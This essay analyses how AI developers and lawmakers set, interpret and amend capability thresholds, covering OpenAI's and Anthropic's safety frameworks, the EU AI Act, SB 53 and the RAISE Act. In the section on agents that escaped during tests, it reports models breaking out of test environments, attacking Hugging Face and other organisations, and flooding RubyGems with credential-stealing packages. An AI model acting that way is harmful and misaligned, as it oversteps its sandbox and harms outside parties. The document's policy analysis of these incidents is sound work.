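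OpenAI's framework also officially states the purpose of each threshold by describing the severe harm it is meant to prevent, much as the recitals of an EU law explain its aims. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Outsiders can use these descriptions to challenge a convenient account of what a threshold was for. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds, settles doubts about which models the framework covers and judges whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which gives some protection against a plainly unreasonable reading.

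*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the watchdog blog ailabwatch, called the 2025 version better organised than the original but "totally inadequate". One complaint was that OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism of the wording is fair, because OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a literal reader can't tell whether that allows a 1% or a 20% chance of failure.

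Anthropic openly assigns interpretation of its policy to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same person proposes amendments and helps decide whether to release models. On Schauer's account, a rule requires these roles to be separate. However, the board must approve amendments, and employees can report a suspected breach to someone other than the officer. Anthropic also gives a rare explicit instruction on how to read its policy, saying that "catastrophic risk" has its "plain meaning" and not the definition in any statute.

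### Clauses about competitors

A developer may doubt that its own restraint will do much good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguard requirements in a capability area if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to show that they are stronger.

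These conditions are fairly strict, because OpenAI's duties stay in place until it has evidence for relaxing them. Public acknowledgement also lets outsiders argue with the decision. But the framework has a second route to weaker safeguards, with fewer conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models. The group could conclude that weaker safeguards are sufficient because dangerous models are already available, and OpenAI could say that it had never lowered its requirements. A purposive reader would apply the competitor clause's conditions to that decision too, because OpenAI could otherwise avoid them easily.

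Anthropic's policy starts from the opposite default. Anthropic promises, in two situations, to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

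Neither promise applies if one close rival is careless, which may be the most likely situation in a race, or if Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. In 2024 Anthropic committed to act as though a dangerous capability were present unless it could show otherwise, so uncertainty led to more safeguards. Under the competitor clauses, Anthropic has no duty to delay when it is uncertain about its rivals. It adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but read literally, this does not commit it to pause.

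### How Anthropic moved away from fixed levels

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels and promised to pause if the safeguards for the next level were not ready. The second version, from October 2024, kept the promise but was much less precise. A model that passed the list of self-replication tasks, now called a "checkpoint", would need further evaluation but would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically. Instead of specifying tests in advance, Anthropic would make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. It also said that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The change was practical, but it weakened the separation between the people who set the tests and the people who applied them.

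At the same time, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had not met "the full letter" of its first policy:

- It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy, though on one reading the policy required an amendment.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
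- Tests in one area were not designed to show the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic has published a list of lapses under its own safety policy, which few other companies have done, and it thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to two of them by relaxing the rules, extending the testing deadline to six months and replacing the fixed safety margin with informal estimates. Both changes may have been sensible, since rushed tests are often poor. They also show how a company that can amend its own policy may treat a breach as evidence that the policy was too strict.

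The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The next big change came in February 2026 with Version 3.0 (2026), which is a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". For each threshold, it lists separately the protections that Anthropic plans to have regardless of what other companies do and what the whole industry should do.

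Anthropic's own plans can differ widely from its recommendations for the industry. For novel biological weapons, it planned protections at least as strong as its existing ones, covering more kinds of use. It recommended that the industry show that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal a model or reliably get around its safeguards. Anthropic aims to promote the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A literal reader can therefore hold Anthropic to the plan, but to the recommendations only in the competitive situations described above.

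Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged this situation had "not yet arisen". It also thought nobody could yet specify which tests and safeguards future models would need, and that its old lists of required controls had been "overly rigid".

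Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* but expected some people to be upset at losing the "hard commitments". Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a strong defence on a literal reading, but Karnofsky also conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably.

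Critics replied that the policy had mattered because of that impression. Staff, customers and lawmakers could reasonably have relied on a promise to pause, and a promise that holds only when competitors behave well offers little protection in a race. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* magazine that the change suggested methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. Painter also worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

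The argument about competitors is a purposive reading that can justify almost any release, because it is based on the good of the world rather than the threshold's purpose. Anthropic wrote the argument into its policy, where people could dispute it, which was better than privately using it to excuse one model from the old pause commitment. But the change also applied to all its later models, so Anthropic gave up more than it would have by reading the old commitment generously once.

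### Reading the small revisions

Anthropic amended version 3 of its policy four times between April and July 2026, and some of the changes made it stricter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help keep the company to its public mission, gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also required itself to disclose, in general terms, when it removes material from the public version of a report, though its previous report had already done so.

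Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons became easier to meet in one way and harder in another. In February, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. By July, the threshold also covered weapons whose harm was comparable to COVID-19, but the model had to be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, allowing a well-funded team to complete the whole process from design to use. A model that gave such a team substantial help with the hardest step, but could not replace the specialist, might have met the old threshold and not the new one. In its summary, Anthropic wrote that the change would "better track the threat model of concern", but did not say whether it made the threshold easier or harder to meet.

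A less visible edit changed when Anthropic's risk reports must cover models it uses only internally. In February, the reports had to cover an internal model if it posed significant extra risk under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for biological and chemical weapons. By July, they had to cover one only for risks from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, or from automated research. The changelog mentions a refined approach to updates about individual models and a new cut-off date for reports, but not this narrowing. The narrowing may matter little, since far fewer people can misuse an internal model.

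Anthropic's public summaries can also be more flattering than its changelog. In March 2025 Anthropic announced "minor updates" on its website, including a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the policy's changelog, it also said it was abandoning an older commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. Both accounts were accurate, but the website left out the abandoned commitment.

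Anthropic documents changes to its safety goals better than changes to its thresholds. It publishes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording and target date of any goal that Anthropic has completed or "meaningfully modified", so anyone can compare the result with the original promise. A similar archive for thresholds, noting whether each change added or removed duties, would save readers from comparing two long documents line by line.

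### Scoring the promises

Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared frameworks more systematically in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from things no company did well.

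Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. A literal reader therefore has no clear condition for pausing to enforce, and a purposive reader knows that a threshold exists to prevent catastrophe but not how small the chance of one has to be.

The scores depend on what Stelling and colleagues thought a good framework should contain, and people who think AI is too unpredictable for numerical risk limits would score the frameworks differently. The study also assessed only documents, and a company could be more or less careful than its framework suggests. Even so, a top score of 35% makes it hard to argue that disputes about interpretation arise only because critics read clear promises uncharitably.

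### Amendment as a way out

A developer that dislikes what a threshold requires can read the words generously or change them. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed the scope of its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft of its models. The only insiders it had excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so, read literally, the standard required protection against a skilled employee who decided to steal a model alone. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

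Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time, as a precaution. Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision" on its website. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that a company should not quietly lower a requirement just before having to meet it.

Anthropic gave reasons based on the standard's purpose. The biological threshold was about large numbers of people gaining access to an unprotected model. A widely shared jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft, and only a few employees could have stolen the model anyway. The threshold for AI research was mainly about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which had little to do with theft. These arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic could have made all of them months earlier, and it did not say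 in the changelog whether its security would have met the old wording.

Amending the footnote was still more honest than leaving it alone and claiming that "state-compromised" covered any employee able to steal a model. Outsiders would have found that reinterpretation hard to detect, while Greenblatt could spot the amendment by comparing two versions of a sentence. An amendment also commits Anthropic to the new wording for later models, whereas the company could drop a generous reading when it was no longer convenient.

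The first version of OpenAI's framework had limits on a model's ability to persuade people, with a Critical level for content strong enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025 because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, and planned to deal with persuasion through its usage policies. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced and reported that OpenAI's own model o3 had recommended restoring the category, at least as a subject for research.

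OpenAI's timing looked better than Anthropic's. Its models had reached only the "medium" level for persuasion, and the old framework allowed it to release models at that level, so no launch seems to have depended on the change. But OpenAI removed a trigger altogether, while Anthropic narrowed one part of a security standard and kept the rest. How suspicious the timing of an amendment looks therefore doesn't show how much of the promise was removed.

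An amendment empties a promise when no likely model could still trigger it, or when the developer can meet the new duty by doing only what it had already planned. Parts of version 3 of Anthropic's policy come close to this. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that would be no harder for Anthropic to implement, Anthropic promises only "a significant effort" to match it and will "not necessarily delay" a model. That promise would be difficult to break. The planned protections against biological weapons commit Anthropic to more, because removing them would plainly break its word.

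A company that delays an amendment can also remain bound by a promise it had meant to revise. In April 2025, when OpenAI had no model with Critical capability, it wrote that it expected to update its framework "before reaching such a level with any model". It had not made that update when it designated Astra, so the old promise to halt development still applied. If the new framework drops or weakens that promise, OpenAI will have made the change after learning what keeping the promise would require.

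A stricter version of the notice rule that the *Asmus* case suggested could offer some protection. A framework could let a developer tighten a threshold at once but apply any loosening only to models that start training after it has published the change. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to apply the old security standard to Claude Opus 4 or admit to not meeting it. The drawback is that a harmless model would keep needless safeguards for as long as it was in use, though its successor would not. An outside body could grant exceptions, provided the developer published its request before the release.

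## How AI laws set triggers and who decides what they mean

Developers write most capability thresholds and usually decide what they mean, but some governments have taken over part of that work. The EU's AI Act sets its own trigger and lets officials correct it in unusual cases. California and New York let companies write their own thresholds but make it unlawful to ignore those thresholds.

### A number that officials can look behind

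The AI Act keeps its strictest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose developers must look for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to measure directly, so the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations in total has them.

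A presumption is a conclusion that stands until somebody disproves it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, after its model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument has to rest on what the model can do. A company that used 2 × 10^25 operations on a flawed training run and ended up with a mediocre chatbot might succeed. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it continues to classify the model as posing systemic risk.

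The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, which include the model's size, its training data, the computing power used, test results and the number of users. A small model that learned from a hidden, much stronger teacher would be an obvious candidate for designation. Its developer could ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons.

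The act therefore starts with a literal trigger and adds a purposive correction. Nearly every developer can tell from the number whether it is covered, and purpose matters only in unusual cases, where it can add or remove duties. In the earlier worked example, this two-way reading worked best with an impartial reader and worst with a self-interested one. The Commission has no model to sell, so it is safer to give this power to the Commission than to a developer. But the Commission also wants European AI companies to prosper, and it knows far less than they do about their models. Developers must tell it about models above the threshold, but officials must first learn enough about a model below the threshold to suspect that it should be covered.

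The purpose of the number is also open to argument. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says it exists to capture the most advanced models, and that the set of covered models may change as the technology improves and society adapts. Recital 111 of the act, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold" that should change over time. If every serious model uses 10^27 operations in a few years, someone who thinks the act is about the frontier would raise the threshold and release today's models from their duties. Someone who thinks it is about preventing harm would point out that those models are still as capable as before, and would want evidence that society had adapted.

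### An official instruction to read for purpose

The act gives little detail on how to assess and reduce risk, so the Commission had independent experts write a code. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the act by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to adopt a framework with risk tiers, its term for capability thresholds.

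The chapter also includes an instruction to interpret it purposively, which company frameworks almost never have. Recital (i) tells readers to interpret everything the signatories promise "in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". It adds that because AI develops so fast, "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation is particularly important" to keep the chapter "effective, relevant, and future-proof". Terms in the glossary keep their defined meanings. If signatories are in doubt about the appendix that lists the risks, they should read it in good faith, considering how likely and severe the harm would be.

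This comes close to a one-way purposive reading, since the only purpose named is to assess and reduce risk. A company could hardly use it to argue that a model should be released sooner because the world needs it. Elsewhere, though, the preamble calls for effort in proportion to the risk and favours more efficient methods that are at least as safe, so a signatory might argue that it had served the purpose of a test it skipped. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, would judge that argument.

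The recital governs the Code and doesn't directly govern the wording of a company's own framework. But signatories promise to implement their frameworks, and a reading that left a serious risk unassessed would be hard to reconcile with that promise. The Code also makes it harder to change a framework quietly. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days and keep a changelog explaining how and why they made it. At least once a year, they must assess whether they have followed the framework and record the reasons for any lapse.

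### Agents that escaped during tests

The first serious dispute about what the act covers began with two accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

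A literal reading favours the companies, but not conclusively. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent attacking a live company is plainly in the real world. But the act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, and neither company intended a trial of that kind. A purposive reader would argue that research is probably exempt because experiments confined to a laboratory do little harm to outsiders, which was no longer true once the agents got out. The EU's judges reasoned similarly about diesel engines when they refused to read an exception so broadly that it would make the ban on defeat devices ineffective. But they have also held that purpose cannot override clear and precise words, and "testing" is fairly clear.

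The EU AI Act may still apply to the Hugging Face attack despite the exemption. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the attack involved both an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release and GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July while the incident was under way. Some lawyers think the act's duties begin when a company starts developing a model for sale in the EU, although officials can't enforce them until the launch. If they are right, the act covers the incident because Sol was involved, and any useful report would have to cover the internal model too.

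Even then, OpenAI had to report only a "serious incident". Lawmakers defined that term for AI systems before they added rules on general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, certain breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only the property category plausibly fits what happened to Hugging Face, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, about 700 agents could join an attack on a company without triggering a duty to report.

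The Commission's guidelines avoid this result by counting serious cybersecurity breaches. The Institute for Law & AI supports that reading because the duty is meant to give regulators information that only developers have. This purposive reading is sensible and makes the law stricter, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. A company can also adopt the narrower reading before any official knows the question has arisen. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not one from May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

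Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed in October that the Commission was looking into both companies. They had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only sent the requests and was assessing the replies. No authority has yet ruled on the exemption.

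### California's number and New York's copy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a simpler trigger. It covers "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Officials cannot extend the law to a dangerous model below this threshold or exempt a harmless one above it at the developer's request.

The duty to publish a safety framework also depends on revenue, and applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million the year before. A startup with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue is exempt from that duty but still has to report serious incidents. A giant company whose best model took 9 × 10^25 operations is exempt from both duties. Startups dispute whether such revenue tests spare them the burden, according to Lawfare.

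Neither outcome depends on how dangerous the model is. The Institute for Law & AI notes that public data don't settle whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack was above 10^26. It recommends that large developers report incidents involving any of their models, which would remove the question. It would also change which incidents must be reported. The theft of a frontier model now counts only if it leads to death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer can't judge with confidence. The institute would instead list events that anyone can observe, such as an autonomous cyberattack, and require a report whether or not harm followed. This would make the law stricter by making it more literal. The institute would also let a state agency add new categories, since no one can foresee every kind of incident.

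The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state could have applied that standard to a danger that no company's threshold described. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended version drops the ban. It largely follows California's law, with the same figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million, but it is stricter in places. It requires a report within 72 hours of an incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has adopted a similar approach, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

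### When a company's promise becomes a duty

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must include the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company chooses these thresholds, not the state. But if the company breaks its own framework, the attorney general, and only the attorney general, can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

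The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, and whether the company has followed its framework. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, but this defence covers only statements. For example, a developer might decide that its model can't hack "many" critical systems, release it, and announce that it has followed its framework. If a court later reads "many" differently, the announcement may be protected as an honest and reasonable mistake, but the release could still be a violation. Because the announcement must also be reasonable, the company can't defend it merely by showing that its engineers sincerely believed a reading that suited the launch.

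A company can change its framework at any time, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification. Read literally, this would allow a developer to loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its justification weeks later. The notice rule suggested by the *Asmus* employment case would require the developer to give notice before making the change.

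All this gives companies a reason to write vague commitments. The attorney general has an easy case against a company that breaks a promise to install a filter if a model solves 60 hacking exercises, but almost no case if the company promised only "appropriate safeguards." The $1 million fine adds little to this incentive, since even a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every eighteen hours, and few would redesign a policy to save it. Their lawyers may do so anyway, because a public finding that a company broke its safety promises would cost much more than the fine.

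A court could intervene to some extent, because SB 53 tells courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Ziosi explains that the act is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, by trusting companies to manage those risks while the government checks their claims. A judge could reasonably find that a framework too vague to inform anybody doesn't "describe" its thresholds. Using the statute's purpose to rewrite a sentence of a company's framework would be harder to justify, because the legislature deliberately left the wording to the company. The contract rule of reading ambiguous words against their author would be a better tool for that, though no court has yet said whether it applies.

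### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The new document's highest cyber tier has nearly the same wording as the old "Critical" threshold, including the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems". But it promises only that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and omits the promise to "halt further development". If California's attorney general thought that OpenAI had paused too little work on Astra, it would be difficult to call this a breach of the SB 53 framework, because the promise to halt is in the older document. The attorney general would have to argue either that the two documents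 should be read together, since OpenAI writes that together they describe its practices, or that the company had misled people about the older one. Critics of the GPT-5.3-Codex release relied on the older document, the Preparedness Framework, and the split makes it harder to impose a fine based on that kind of argument.

OpenAI may have an innocent reason for having two documents, since the laws use definitions it did not choose and the new framework is broader in some ways, with tiers for loss of control. But the split also fits the worry about vague drafting, because a company that faces penalties for breaking only one of its documents has a reason to keep its most demanding promises in the other.

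OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people. OpenAI's new framework uses California's figure of 50 deaths but keeps several of the old capability descriptions. A threshold designed to catch a model that could help kill thousands may be too high to catch one that could help kill sixty. Someone interpreting the thresholds in light of the law's purpose would therefore lower them, which OpenAI has not done.

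OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", as the Code requires, but the word "many" is no easier to measure than before. The Code also calls for at least one tier that the model has not reached. The cyber scale stops at Tier 3, so if Astra's Critical rating carries over, OpenAI needs a fourth tier. According to the framework, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they were. Because this only describes past caution, a literal reader could not hold the company to it in future.

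### Who has the last word

The company always interprets its triggers first, and in California often no one else interprets them after that. The state's attorney general can go to court only after something has gone wrong, and has no special power to test a model or order a technical investigation. The European Commission has much more power. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't watch how officials test its model.

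The main weakness of the tax courts as an example for AI is that they rule too late, and the regulation also addresses this. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings if it finds at first sight that the developer has broken the act and that there is a risk of serious damage. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and can challenge a decision before the EU's courts. Those courts will make the final decision on what the act means, probably years after the disputed models have become obsolete.

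Since October 2026, another group of readers has worked inside the companies. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their strongest internal models with METR but approved which private information it could publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering an agreed scope. These four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

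None of these assessors decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they can publish their disagreement. This matters because one-way purposive reading needs an outsider who can see how the tests were run, and until this autumn there rarely was one. The developer mentioned earlier that cut its hacking exercises to ten minutes could hide this from the public, but not easily from an assessor working in its office. However, the companies invited these assessors and set the terms. A delay of a few weeks would also matter if the company released the model in the meantime.

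Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. If the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, it may prefer one that reads thresholds in its favor, a familiar problem with company auditors. The European Commission's rules on its own experts are more careful because officials must consider any contract an expert had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. An assessor who had spent the year working inside Anthropic might therefore not be able to test Claude for the EU.

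### Two new candidates for a trigger

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed new laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. The laws would also stop companies from training or releasing models past set levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay, 2026). Somebody would have to decide what improvement "corresponds" to a given capability. Two weeks earlier, Leicht (2026) had complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to implement it.

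The speed limit is more specific and would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a "significantly more capable" model to improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead.

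The length of a 14-day waiting period is clear, but people could dispute when it starts, because developers save working copies of a model throughout training. An engineer who used a copy saved a week before training finished would follow the wording but defeat the purpose. A developer could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If each new model is 10% better than the last by some measure, none may be "significantly" more capable than its predecessor, even though five such steps produce a 61% gain. A purposive reading would cover the early copy and compare each model with the last one that was subject to the wait.

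The exception for safety work could loosen the limit. A tool that finds faults in training code makes models safer but also speeds up development of the next one, and staff who believe their next model will be the safest so far could sincerely describe most of their research as safety work. Embedded assessors could check such descriptions if they had a log of what the new model did during the 14 days. Parekh reports that Amodei presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so for now Anthropic can resolve any doubt about what they mean by changing them.

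Amodei also credited OpenAI with a new measure of capability, perplexity, which OpenAI set out in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as unsure of the next token (a word or piece of a word) as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Perplexity is e^(S/N), where N is the number of tokens and S is the model's total surprise, the sum of −ln(p) for the probability p that it gave each actual token.

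A law that covered any model with a perplexity below some figure would set a bright line. In one respect, this would be better than a training compute threshold, because a developer that got the same predictive skill from a tenth of the compute would fall below the compute threshold but still be covered by this one. However, developers could easily manipulate perplexity unless the law fixed how to calculate it. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 300. The first splits the passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of e^1.2, or about 3.3, while the second splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of e^1.5, or about 4.5. With a limit of 4, the law would cover only the first. Dividing the surprise by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score.

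The choice of text is harder to fix. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so outsiders can't check the result, but a published text would soon end up in training data. The measure also applies to a base model, the product of the first and longest stage of training. Later stages can make a model much better at hacking but worse at predicting ordinary text, so a developer that tested only the finished model could report a reassuring score for a more dangerous system. A regulator would need to keep the test text secret, test the base model itself, and retain a power like the Commission's to designate models that the test missed.

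## How developers have decided whether a threshold was crossed

No regulator has yet ruled on whether a model crossed a capability threshold, so developers have made nearly all of these decisions. Until spring 2025, they mostly reported that their models fell below the thresholds. Since then, they have often reported that they can't tell whether a model has crossed one, and that they will act as though it has.

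### Acting on doubt

Anthropic made a precautionary designation of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. In one of its trials, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant danger. On a literal reading, the model's result was within the acceptable range. But each average had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8, and Anthropic decided it could not rule out the danger.

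This reading made the rule stricter for Anthropic itself, which then had to put the safeguards in place. That was manageable because the safeguards were nearly ready, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier, and it could still launch on time. The designation also didn't guarantee the protection it required. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure in August 2026 that the filters that block questions about biological weapons had not run on some contractors' conversations for the first eleven months.

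OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but gave it the safeguards for a High rating. OpenAI has treated the GPT-5 models the same way.

Google DeepMind deals with the same doubt by setting a warning level below the threshold, as Anthropic did in its 2023 policy. A model that reaches the warning level has not reached the threshold, but a revised version might within months. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level for assisting cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind responded by speeding up its work on safeguards.

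### Three passes and no proof

In February 2026 OpenAI made its first precautionary designation for hacking when it treated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as having High cybersecurity capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High capability if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

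OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill and set a pass mark, which it called a canary threshold. On professional hacking puzzles, GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reliably break into web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time and its predecessor 87%. The biggest change was on the Cyber Range, a set of 15 attack scenarios in simulated networks, where one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios and its predecessor passed 8. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three pass marks.

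OpenAI called excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, because each test leaves out something a real attacker would face. The puzzles have pre-scripted solutions, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the Cyber Range has no defenders who might notice an intruder. Irregular, an outside security firm, also found evidence against the model having High capability. It tested the model on a different set of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them.

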